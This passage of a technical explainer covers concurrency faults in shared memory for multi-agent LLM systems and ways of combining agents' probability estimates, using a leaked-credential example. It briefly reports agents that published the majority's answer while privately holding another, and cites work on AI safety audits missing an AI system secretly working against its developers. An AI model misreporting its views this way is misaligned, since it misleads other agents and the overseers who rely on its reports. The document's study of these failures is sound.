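Without a check, the grant goes through, and an account that may be in a stranger's hands can now read payroll records. (The next section shows how the two findings combine to give 56%.)

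A version check prevents this. The store raises the version number whenever the estimate changes. When the operations agent reads the estimate, the runtime records that the agent saw version 7 and makes the grant conditional on the estimate still being at that version. At 09:24:40 the estimate is at version 8, so the database rejects the grant. The agent reads the new estimate and starts an investigation instead.

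The check must cover both the estimate the agent read and the permission record it is about to change. Nobody else changed the permission record, so checking only that record would allow the grant.

The database also has to check the version and apply the grant in one indivisible step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation on the PostgreSQL database. When they deliberately made a change between a separate check and the write, unsafe writes got through in 45.5% of decisions, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, the figure was at most 0.2%, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault.

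If the condition and the write concern different records, a single database command may not be enough. In one test, a command was meant to delete a file only if no other record referred to it. When another program was in the middle of adding a reference, the command could use a snapshot of the database that didn't yet include the reference, and it deleted the file in all 100 trials. Zheng and colleagues fixed this by having both programs briefly lock the file's record first. In the leaked-credential example, the coordinator would take such a lock to change the estimate and the runtime would take the same lock to apply the grant, but neither would hold it while a model was generating.

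The runtime should record the version number rather than rely on the language model to supply it. When three small models supplied it, 4.9% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. The same test had no unsafe writes when the runtime recorded the number.

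### Khan's five anomalies

In March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by agents. A definition would have to cover when agents can see one another's writes, in what order, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting entries. Khan's June paper formally defines five things that can go wrong. Most of them closely resemble problems in database theory, and Khan does not claim to have discovered them.

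- *Stale generation*: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes a result based on the old value. The permission grant is an example.
- *Phantom tool*: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call. The operations agent decides to use a "suspend account" tool, and an engineer removes the tool while the agent is drafting.
- *Causal cascade*: an agent withdraws a result, but another agent's work based on it survives. The login agent withdraws its alert after finding that an employee was travelling, but a report that blames the permission change on "the intruder" stays in the store.
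- *Reordered tool effects*: an agent issues actions in one order and they take effect in another. The operations agent asks for a new key and then for the old one to stop working. The old key stops first, and the service goes down.
- *Split view*: two copies of the store give different values for the same entry. The login agent's copy lists the account as active after the operations agent's copy lists it as cut off.

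Khan arranges the first four into levels of protection. Level 0 allows all of them. Level 1 prevents stale generation, level 2 also prevents causal cascades, level 3 also prevents reordered effects, and level 4 also prevents phantom tools. This order is a practical choice, and a designer could add the protections in any order. Split view is outside the levels because it requires several copies of the store, and the main model has only one.

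Machine-checked proofs show that a suitable design exists for every level. Khan also ran level 1 with live agents and put real agent sessions through the level 2 software, but tested levels 3 and 4 mainly on artificial schedules.

To simplify, the analysis assumes that all of an operation's writes to the store appear at once, that no agent is malicious, and that generation is deterministic, so a model always produces the same output from the same input. Real models' outputs vary, and an agent might have written the same thing even with the fresh value. According to Khan, the proofs about detecting and preventing anomalies hold without determinism, but concluding that a stale read affected the result requires it.

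Khan therefore measured how often a stale value changed an agent's decision, by giving agents the fresh value instead and comparing their decisions. An agent reviewing a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineer agent resolving a support ticket in 18 of 33, and an editor agent writing a definition in none of 100. In these cases the stale value was an entry that nobody had filled in yet. In a separate task, where agents chose a priority from an old or a new value, the choice changed in 75% of 200 cases, mostly when the two values fell on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Agents that assess risk resemble the reviewer more than the editor, so stale values are probably a serious problem for them.

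### How often stale generation occurred, and what prevention cost

Khan ran three small workflows 100 times each with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then repeated them with two forms of protection. Locking keeps other agents away from an entry while one agent uses it. Snapshot isolation gives each agent a fixed view of the store, and the runtime rejects an agent's write if another agent has changed something that agent read.

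| Workflow | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute: one agent writes a plan, then another reads it | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage: three agents handle a ticket, with overlapping reads | 35% | 0% | 3% |
| Edit and review: both agents read a document before either changes it | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed one workflow to avoid overlapping reads and the other to guarantee them, so the 1% and 100% are weak evidence of how real systems behave. Even the 35% comes from one particular design.

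Snapshot isolation missed 3% of triage sessions because it checked only operations that wrote something. In those sessions, an agent read an old version of the ticket and handed over to the next agent without writing to the store. The same could happen if an agent reads the 17% estimate and messages a colleague that the account looks safe, but writes nothing to the store. A stricter version, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks operations that only read.

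Snapshot isolation used few extra tokens in these tests. The clearest increase was about 8%, on the plan-and-execute workflow, in a comparison of 30 matched pairs of sessions. Locking raised token use on triage to about 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made little or no difference on the other two workflows.

Agents use more tokens as conflicts increase, because each attempt that the runtime rejects adds roughly one repeated generation. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, the percentage of extra tokens was about 1.08 times the percentage of rejected attempts. At that ratio, agents use about 11% more tokens if the runtime rejects one attempt in ten, and about 54% more if it rejects half.

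Lyu and colleagues found much higher overhead on ten tasks where agents often conflicted. Rejecting and restarting agents used 1.83 times as many tokens as running them one at a time, and took slightly longer. Locks made the work only 4% faster, and agents often deadlocked, each waiting for something the other held. The overhead was probably higher because a rejected agent in these tests had to redo an entire task, while one in Khan's tests had to redo a single step. Designers can therefore save work by dividing long tasks into short cycles of reading and writing, each with its own check.

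Khan also looked for stale generation in a public collection of agent records. The software could read 600 of them, about half of the collection, and Khan found no cases, but few of these records involved agents reading and changing the same data. In workflows modelled on public templates, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. How often it occurs seems to depend mainly on whether agents can change data that others are using.

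### Lost updates and reordered effects in deployed software

A lost update, in which one write silently replaces another, is a simpler fault than stale generation. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A to-do list was visible to users while the agents worked but disappeared when the agents finished. A later step had sent an update with an empty to-do field, and by default the new value replaced the old one. Adding a rule for merging the two values kept the list in place. However, the rule conflicted with another component's definition of the same field, so all the components that write to an entry need to agree on how to combine updates.

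Lost updates can be frequent. Khan asked four agents on Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory, to add their next steps to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta limits stale reads by giving each agent the current text before every generation step, but this didn't stop agents from overwriting each other's additions.

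Actions can also take effect in the wrong order without any visible sign. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, runs the tool calls from a single turn at the same time. In Khan's test, an agent had to create a database, fill it and then direct live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini issued several calls in one turn in all 30 runs, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. In some runs, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The conversation record still listed the results in the correct order. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by issuing one call at a time. Waiting for each call to finish before starting the next also removed the fault. Khan simulated the tools' delays, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in real deployments.

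Designers can add version checks to existing systems by putting a software layer between the agents and the store. *S-Bus* (2026) does this, but its guarantees cover only the reads the layer can observe, which were 26.1% of all reads in one test workload. An agent may also rely on information it read much earlier or received in a message, and the layer has no version number for that.

### Comparing the remedies

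| Remedy | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Other agents wait until one has finished with an entry | Brief writes to a busy entry | Long waits and deadlocks if an agent holds it while generating |
| Version check | The store rejects a write if anything it relied on has changed | Entries where conflicts are rare | Repeated work, even after harmless changes |
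| Condition check | The store rejects a write only if a stated safety condition no longer holds | Entries that often change in harmless ways | Misses dangers that nobody wrote into the condition |
| Notification | The runtime sends each affected agent the change, and the agent repairs its work | Long tasks with many steps | Relies on the model to judge which changes matter |
| Append-only log | Agents add entries and never overwrite any | Evidence and alerts | Agents must work out the current state and may have missed the latest entries |
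| Mergeable data type | A fixed rule combines copies that agents changed separately | Sets of alerts, counts | Can't enforce rules that link several entries |
| Expiry time | Agents may not use a value after a set time | Estimates and permissions | The value may change before it expires |
| Withdrawal of dependent claims | The runtime cancels everything based on a retracted claim | Claims that other agents build on | Can't undo effects outside the system |

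#### Checking a version or a condition

In the example, a condition check would apply the grant only if the leak estimate was still 50% or lower. It would block the grant at 56%. If the estimate had moved from 17% to 19%, it would allow the grant, but a version check would reject it. Zheng and colleagues compared the two checks on 1,600 harmless changes. The version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write when the conditions covered the danger.

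They then tested five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught the three that changed the same record. A version check therefore seems better for actions that are hard to undo, while a condition check is more useful where harmless changes would otherwise keep blocking routine work.

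The reason given for a rejection also affects whether agents retry. Zheng and colleagues studied rejections after which no retry was safe. Agents still retried 48.2% of the time when the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when it gave the failed condition and the current value. The operations agent's notice should therefore give both the leak estimate, 56%, and the limit for grants, 50%.

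#### Letting agents repair their own work

Lyu and colleagues propose notifications as an alternative to locking or restarting agents. Their software ranks the agents before they start. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, that agent receives a message and decides which of its steps to redo. Every tool that makes a reversible change includes a way to undo it. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, must wait until all higher-priority agents have finished.

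On the ten tasks with frequent conflicts, this approach was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Correctness was within 5% of that baseline. But the approach depends on the model's judgment, and in 5% of trials DeepSeek v4 flash misjudged whether a change mattered. For a serious action such as a permission grant, keeping a version check as well would be sensible.

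#### Merging evidence and withdrawing claims

Some data types are designed so that copies can be merged in any order with the same result. For example, if one copy of a set of alerts holds the login alert and another holds the permission alert, the merged set holds both. The result is also the same if an entry arrives twice.

A single stored probability is harder to merge. Suppose two copies of the store both start with an estimate of 5%. One receives the login and its estimate rises to 24%, while the other receives the permission change and its estimate rises to 17%. It is impossible to determine from 24% and 17% alone whether they rest on the same finding or on different ones. If the store keeps the evidence entries instead, the coordinator can merge them and recalculate the estimate, though it still needs each entry's provenance to catch repeats.

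Withdrawing a claim requires a record of everything that depends on it. In Khan's level 2 software, each operation carries a list of the results it used, directly or indirectly. When an agent withdraws a result, the runtime cancels every operation that lists it. Khan used 600 sessions in which a supervisor could withdraw a plan after another agent had acted on it, and the supervisor did so in 120. The dependent work survived every time without the lists and never with them. The software cancels dependent work by design, so this result shows that it runs as intended, not that models behave well. Cancelling an operation doesn't undo outside actions such as sending an email, so the runtime should also report which of these actions relied on the withdrawn claim.

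### When agents can avoid coordination

Many of these remedies make agents wait for one another or repeat work, but some tasks don't need this. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, drawing on a paper by Hellerstein and Alvaro, explains that under the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can reach consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never force it to withdraw one.

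If no later message can overturn a conclusion, an agent can announce it as soon as its own information supports it. Agents that receive the messages in different orders may reach the conclusion at different times, but all of them reach it once the messages have arrived. If a later message could overturn the conclusion, the agent must check with the others whether any such message is still on its way before announcing it.

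Risk alerts are monotonic in this sense. "At least one agent has reported a strange login" stays true whatever arrives next, so every agent can broadcast alerts immediately. An all-clear is not monotonic, because "no agent has an unexplained alert" becomes false as soon as a delayed alert arrives.

Suppose the coordinator issues an all-clear at 09:30 while an alert from the permissions agent is still on its way. The login agent receives the all-clear first and the alert second, so it treats the alert as open. The operations agent receives the alert first, so it treats the alert as closed. The two agents now assess the risk differently even though they received the same messages.

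The coordinator can reduce this problem by naming the alerts that each all-clear covers, such as "alerts 12 and 13 are explained". Any other alert then stays open, whatever order the messages arrive in. The coordinator still needs a report from every agent before announcing that no alerts are open.

Action thresholds aren't monotonic either, because the estimated probability of a leak can fall as well as rise. Suppose one agent receives proof of an employee's trip before it learns of the strange login, and another receives the proof afterward. Only the second may see its estimate go above 80% and cut off access. All four agents can collect evidence without coordination, but it is safer for one of them to decide when the group has crossed a threshold.

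The blog post also uses the theorem to explain why a shared notebook reduced hallucination errors by 18% in a travel-planning experiment. Agents could add to the notebook but not edit it. The experiment didn't compare it with an editable one, so it doesn't test that explanation.

### When the network splits

A network fault can divide agents into groups that cannot exchange messages. Suppose the operations agent reads an estimate of 17% and then loses contact with the store, where the estimate rises to 56%. The agent can act on the outdated 17% or wait for the connection to return. No design removes this choice, because the agent cannot learn of the change while it is disconnected. More generally, during a network split, a system cannot guarantee both that every read returns the latest value and that every request gets an answer, a result known as the CAP theorem.

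Sending every read to a single main copy of the store is one way to favour up-to-date values. Khan proves that two reads of the same version from such a copy always return the same value. Split views arise when agents read other copies that have fallen behind. If every read must go to the main copy, however, agents that lose contact with it get no answer.

For each type of action, a company can compare the harm from acting on old data with the harm from waiting for an update, and decide in advance which its agents should do.

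| Action during a split | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record evidence or raise an alert | Continue | The entries can be merged later |
| Cut off access when the last estimate was above 80% | Act, if the estimate has not expired | Locking out a legitimate user for an hour usually does less harm than a missed leak |
| Grant a permission or restore access | Wait | Nobody can take back data that an outsider has already copied |
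| Issue an all-clear | Wait | There may be an alert on the other side of the split |

These defaults depend on the service. If cutting off an account would stop a hospital's systems, the company might choose a smaller step, such as blocking large data exports. An agent can't tell at first whether the store is slow or unreachable, so it needs a time limit after which the rules for a split apply. A short limit leads to unnecessary interruptions, and a long one leaves the agent waiting during a real emergency.

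When the connection returns, the store should merge the evidence from both sides before any agent resumes normal work. The coordinator can then recalculate the estimate and review each action taken during the split, using the version number that action was based on. If the operations agent cut off an account's access at an estimate of 85% and the merged evidence gives 24%, the agent can restore access and tell the other agents why.

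## Combining the agents' evidence into one probability

In the leaked-credential example, the store holds records of the strange login, the odd permission change and the advisory agent's repeat of the login alert. Applying Bayes' rule to the login and the permission change gives a 56% probability of a leak, so the group investigates. Averaging the agents' estimates gives 21%, and the group takes no action. Counting the repeated alert as new evidence gives 88%, and the operations agent cuts off access without good reason.

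### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 5% probability of a leak means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if there is a leak, divided by its probability if there isn't. For the login it is 6 and for the permission change it is 4. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

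odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

The odds before any finding are the prior odds. The table applies the rule to the example.

| What the estimate uses | Odds of a leak | Probability | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1 to 19 | 5% | Nothing |
| Login only | 6 to 19 | 24% | Nothing |
| Permission change only | 4 to 19 | 17% | Nothing |
| Average of the two agents' estimates | – | 21% | Nothing |
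| Login and permission change | 6 × 4 = 24 to 19 | 56% | Investigates |
| Login counted twice, and permission change | 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 to 19 | 88% | Cuts off access |

Averaging fails here because an average can never be higher than the highest estimate. The login agent reached 24% without knowing about the permission change. Learning about the change should raise that estimate, but averaging it with the permissions agent's 17% lowers it.

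### When findings go together

Multiplying 6 by 4 is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent. This means that, on days with a leak, a strange login makes an odd permission change neither more nor less likely, and that the same is true on days without one. If this fails, the ratio for the permission change has to take the login into account:

P(change, given login and leak) / P(change, given login and no leak).

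Suppose such a change appears on 8% of days with a leak and 2% of days without one, which gives the ratio of 4. Suppose also that employees who move to a foreign office often log in from a new country and receive new permissions on the same day. A change might then appear on 4% of leak-free days with a strange login. The ratio falls to 2, the odds are 12 to 19, and the probability is 39%, too low for an investigation.

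Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. If intruders who log in tend to give themselves new permissions, the change might appear on 16% of leak days with a strange login. If the other figure stays at 2%, the ratio is 8 and the probability of a leak is 72%. So a coordinator shouldn't automatically discount findings that tend to occur together. It needs to assess whether a leak or an innocent cause better explains the combination. If past records contain few days with both findings, the coordinator can try several plausible ratios and check whether the recommended action changes.

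### Counting the same evidence twice

The advisory agent repeats any login alert it finds in the store, whether or not there is a leak. So once the coordinator has counted the original alert, the repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate at 56%. The coordinator can assign that ratio only if the provenance record links the repeat to the original.

Reports from one source are not always copies of each other, however. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much a partly redundant report is worth. In their test, two sources each produced three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were independent, 1.70 when the correlation was 0.3, 1.27 when it was 0.6, and 1 when the reports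 were copies. The common instruction to count each source once is therefore exact only for copies, and otherwise discards evidence.

Shao and colleagues gave four models these reports and told them how strongly the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. Telling the models to count each source once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. For Opus and Sol, the instruction introduced a typical error of about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent. All four models ran with little or no reasoning. The results suggest that the two stronger models can do the arithmetic when given the degree of dependence, but logs and bulletins rarely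 include that figure.

An aggregator generally can't tell from the reports alone how many independent sources they came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that identical sets of reports can come from one source or from several, and can therefore justify different conclusions. Bara also had LLM agents extract information from synthetic documents. As the number of reports on a single document rose from 1 to 32, a method that assumed the reports were independent became far too confident, and the share of its stated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. A filter for similar reports didn't solve the problem, because it responded strongly to how the reports were presented and hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources.

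### Errors shared by copies of one model

A company might run three copies of the login agent on the same log and treat their agreement as confirmation. If the coordinator counted three independent findings, the ratio would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and the probability of a leak 92%. But copies of one model tend to misread the same things. A standard formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to LLMs, gives the number of independent agents that *N* correlated ones are worth:

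*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three copies and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.07. Raising 6 to the power 1.07 gives a ratio of about 6.8 and a probability of 26%, barely above the 24% from one copy. This use of the formula is an approximation, since it is exact only for certain bell-shaped errors.

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for some tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies provided about as much evidence as 1.1 independent agents. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers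 within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement after a debate did not indicate accuracy.

These models had only 3 to 72 billion parameters, but larger ones have the same problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer a teammate's habits in cooperative tasks.

| Model | One copy is wrong | All three are wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
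|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but when one copy was wrong, the other two usually were too. Extra copies of a strong model may therefore protect against mistakes less than its low error rate suggests.

Using different models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed most, according to a measure based on file compression, had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges.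 For the leaked credential, a second log would probably add more information than a second model reading the first log. In Bara's tests, the overconfidence disappeared when 16 reports came from 16 separate sources.

Shared errors can also make the combined risk estimate too low. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that produce several studies of whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers. If the agents share a blind spot and readers treat the studies as independent, the overall safety assessment will be too reassuring. Three copies of the login agent that all report "nothing unusual" pose the same problem.

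### Pooling opinions

When agents report only their probabilities, the system can combine them with a rule called an opinion pool. The two standard kinds are linear and logarithmic. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as raising each agent's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. In both, the weights add up to one. With equal weights, the login and permissions agents' estimates combine to 21% in a linear pool and 20% in a logarithmic pool.

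A linear pool makes sense if one agent's whole assessment is probably right but nobody knows which agent's. Each agent's weight is then the probability that its assessment is the right one. A logarithmic pool suits agents that share most of their evidence and will keep receiving new evidence in common, because the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after an update. Suppose two equally weighted agents estimate 10% and 90%, and both then receive a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9. The logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order. The linear pool gives 90% if the agents pool first and 74% if they update first.

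Neither rule suits agents with separate evidence, because both keep the result between the individual estimates. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, test a correction that multiplies all the agents' odds and removes the extra copies of the prior. For two agents, this means dividing by the prior odds once:

(6/19 × 4/19) / (1/19) = 24/19.

The division gives the correct probability of a leak, 56%. Without it, the result would be 6%, lower than either agent's estimate, because the group would count the low initial probability of a leak twice. In a task where three agents had conditionally independent sensor readings, the division gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

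The correction can't recover information that the probabilities leave out. Suppose the login agent knows which of two equally common keys the stranger used, and the permissions agent knows which of the two has leaked. Alone, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50%, but comparing the two key names shows whether they match. In a similar task about product specifications, Chu and Shen found that corrected pooling was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications was right in all 60. Agents should therefore exchange conclusions only when they can't exchange findings and likelihood ratios. Long evidence is harder to use, though. When Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25 right.

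### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine sensor readings have a method for estimates that may share an unknown history. Suppose two agents estimate when an intruder first entered, and each attaches a variance, the expected squared error. Covariance intersection combines estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, as follows:

1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂

*x* = *V* × [*w* × *x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *x*₂/*V*₂],

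where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. For bell-shaped uncertainty, this is a logarithmic pool. *State Estimation* (2026), a text on the subject, explains that the result is consistent for any such weight, which means that it doesn't claim more precision than it has. This assumes that the original variances were honest.

Suppose one agent estimates 10 minutes past nine and the other estimates 12, each with a variance of 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same variances to show why unknown dependence matters. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 11 minutes past nine. Its variance is 0.5 if the agents' errors are independent, but still 1 if both agents copied the same clock error. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1 in both cases.

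The method loses precision when the errors are in fact independent. For two measurements with equal variances, it reports a variance twice as large as necessary, as though the second measurement had added nothing. When the variances are unequal and there is only one quantity to estimate, it can do no better than keep the more precise estimate. It is more useful when agents estimate several quantities and each is better at a different one.

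For the leak, equal logarithmic weights give a probability of 20%, and the group misses a case that deserves investigation. Combining evidence cautiously can therefore understate a danger. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors exchange innovations (the differences between new measurements and predicted ones) where possible, and use covariance intersection if that isn't enough. The likelihood ratios in the four agents' reports serve the same purpose as innovations.

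### Aumann's theorem and its limits

Agents can learn from each other even if they exchange only probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that the login agent's estimate is 24%. Then it is also common knowledge that the actual situation belongs to some set *M*, and the login agent would estimate 24% in every situation in *M*. The average probability of a leak over *M* is therefore 24%. If the permissions agent's estimate is also common knowledge, it must equal the average over *M* for the same reason. With a common prior, there is only one such average, so the two estimates are the same.

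The theorem doesn't show how agents reach agreement, but *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that agents with finitely many possible pieces of information do so by repeatedly announcing their probabilities and updating. In an example from the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Bob knows that the world is in state 1, 2 or 3, and gives an event a probability of 1/3. Carly knows only that the world is in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives the same event a probability of 1/2.

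Carly learns nothing from Bob's announcement, because he would also have said 1/3 in state 4. In that state, however, hearing her say 1/2 would have changed his answer. When he repeats 1/3, she can rule out state 4 and move to 1/3 herself. An agent can therefore learn from another agent's answer even when it stays the same. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two agents can repeat the same conflicting answers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

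The agreed probability may still differ from the one the agents would reach by pooling all their evidence. In the example with two keys, both agents say 50% and have no reason to revise, although their combined information would determine the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model, where the exact probabilities almost always reveal the evidence behind them. They are probably more common among LLM agents, which tend to report round numbers, so different evidence can lead to the same reported probability.

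In principle, agents can reach agreement quickly. Aaronson proves in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each one knows. Getting within ten percentage points takes on the order of 100 bits.

LLM agents don't reliably meet the theorem's conditions:

- **A common prior.** Different models or instructions can produce different starting points. If one agent starts at 5% and another at 1%, the same two findings take them to 56% and 20%. Storing the prior and its source alongside the findings would prevent this.
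- **Correct updating.** Haiku and Luna gave reports the wrong weight even when they knew how the reports depended on one another.
- **Honest reports.** In the tests by Mansuri and colleagues, some agents published the majority's answer while privately giving another. Others would learn the wrong lesson from such an answer.
- **Knowledge of what others could have seen.** Carly can interpret Bob's answer only because she knows what he would have said in each state. An agent that doesn't know which logs another reads can't do this.
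- **Common knowledge of the estimates.** Uncertain delivery times rule it out in the strict sense. This may be the least serious failure, because *Common Knowledge, Regained* proves a version of the result that allows for such delays, and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes one in which near-certainty about each other's estimates forces them to be close.

### How groups of language models update

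A fully Bayesian agent would have to remember everything it had observed and heard. Agents in models of non-Bayesian social learning need to remember less. In each round, an agent updates its own probabilities on a new private observation using Bayes' rule, then pools the result with its neighbours' probabilities. Early models used a linear pool, while many later ones use a logarithmic pool.

Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested the logarithmic version at EPFL in Switzerland, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to identify a film from three candidates. One network had 12 agents and another had 23. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a descriptive tag, such as "crime", and revised its probabilities. It then received its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own again. In the larger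 network, some tags were single words cut from longer phrases, and a few belonged to the wrong film. The team ran each experiment ten times.

The team compared these results with the predictions of the model of social learning. To calculate the predictions, they estimated the evidential weight of each tag by showing it to the LLM in a fresh context, and assumed that agents trusted all their neighbours equally. The LLM agents' probabilities closely followed the predictions, and the average gap between the two stayed fairly stable over the 15 rounds. Both groups settled on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*.

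The result is encouraging for predicting how such groups behave, but the set-up favoured the model. The prompts split each round into the same two steps as the theory, and agents exchanged numbers instead of arguments. The tag weights also came from the LLM, so the close fit doesn't show that the LLM interpreted the tags correctly. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with a wrong model of their evidence made persistent errors, even when they had enough information to find the truth.

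The theory also predicts that groups find the truth because new evidence keeps arriving, but the four monitoring agents have just two findings. If the advisory and operations agents stay at 5% and all four pool their estimates with equal logarithmic weights, each finding counts for only a quarter of its strength, and every agent arrives at 10%. Further rounds won't change that estimate because the agents already agree. To reach 56%, the agents have to pass on the two findings, and a program has to multiply the prior odds by each finding's likelihood ratio once.

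## Putting risks on one scale and setting thresholds for action

The two findings in the leaked-credential example combine to give a 56% probability of a leak, but agents that accept this figure can still disagree about the risk. The permissions agent may rate the risk "high" because the billing account can export customer records, while the operations agent rates it "moderate" because it assumes that a stolen password is useless without a second login code. Both have handled the evidence correctly but are assessing different things. Designers can prevent much of this disagreement by defining what the agents measure before they score any risks, and by deriving the action thresholds from costs.

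### What to fix in advance

NIST's guide to risk assessments sets out four steps: prepare the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and keep them up to date. To prepare, an organisation states the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions and sources of information, and the scales and rules it will use. The assessors then identify threats and weaknesses, estimate likelihood and impact, and combine the two into a level of risk. NIST lets each organisation choose its own scales, but expects it to write them down first, because different assessors are then more likely to reach the same result from the same data.

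For a group of agents, six choices matter most.

| What to fix | Leaked-credential example | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An outsider copies customer records | One agent scores data theft and another scores an outage |
| Asset | The billing account and the customer database it opens | One agent assumes that the credential opens only a test server |
| Time span | Losses over the next 24 hours if nobody acts | One agent scores a day and another scores a year |
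| Unit of likelihood | Probability of a leak, in per cent | "Likely" means 60% to one agent and 90% to another |
| Unit of severity | One cost unit for every kind of loss | Agents cannot compare lost records with hours of downtime |
| Existing safeguards | Counted once, in the expected loss | Agents count a safeguard twice or not at all |

Agents that hold the same belief can appear to disagree if they report risk over different time spans. If an outage has a 1% chance of happening each month, independently of other months, it has an 11% chance of happening within a year, so one agent may report 1% and another 11% without disagreeing.

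Agents can also confuse the probabilities before and after a safeguard. Suppose the second login code stops nine out of ten outsiders who have a stolen password. The probability of a leak is still 56%, but the probability that an outsider can get in is 5.6%. If the login agent reports 5.6% without saying that it already includes the login code, the operations agent may apply the safeguard again and get 0.56%. In the leaked-credential example, the probability refers to the leak itself, so the login code reduces the expected loss, not the probability.

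### What labels such as "high" leave open

NIST offers sample scales that divide scores from 0 to 100 into five labels: Very Low (0–4), Low (5–20), Moderate (21–79), High (80–95) and Very High (96–100). The scores express judgment and aren't probabilities in the strict sense, but an agent could easily treat them as percentages. It would then label estimates of 24% and 56% both "Moderate", although the group should investigate only the second. It would also label 17% "Low" and 24% "Moderate", although neither calls for action.

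The same word can also mean different things on different scales. NIST has a separate likelihood scale for accidents and errors, on which "Moderate" includes events that happen between one and ten times a year. An outage that happens at random moments, five times a year on average, is more than 99% likely to happen at least once in a given year. It counts as "Moderate", while an attack that is almost certain counts as "Very High".

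Combining likelihood with impact hides more detail. In NIST's sample table, a very likely event with a low impact is a "Low" risk, and so is an unlikely event with a high impact. A company might accept the small, frequent loss but buy insurance against the rare, severe one. An agent that reads only "leak risk: low" can't tell which kind of risk it faces.

NIST warns that experts may reach significantly different results unless each risk label has a clear definition or good examples. It recommends giving the reasons for each rating. Agents can also store the probability and expected loss alongside those reasons, and software can then produce a label when a person needs a summary.
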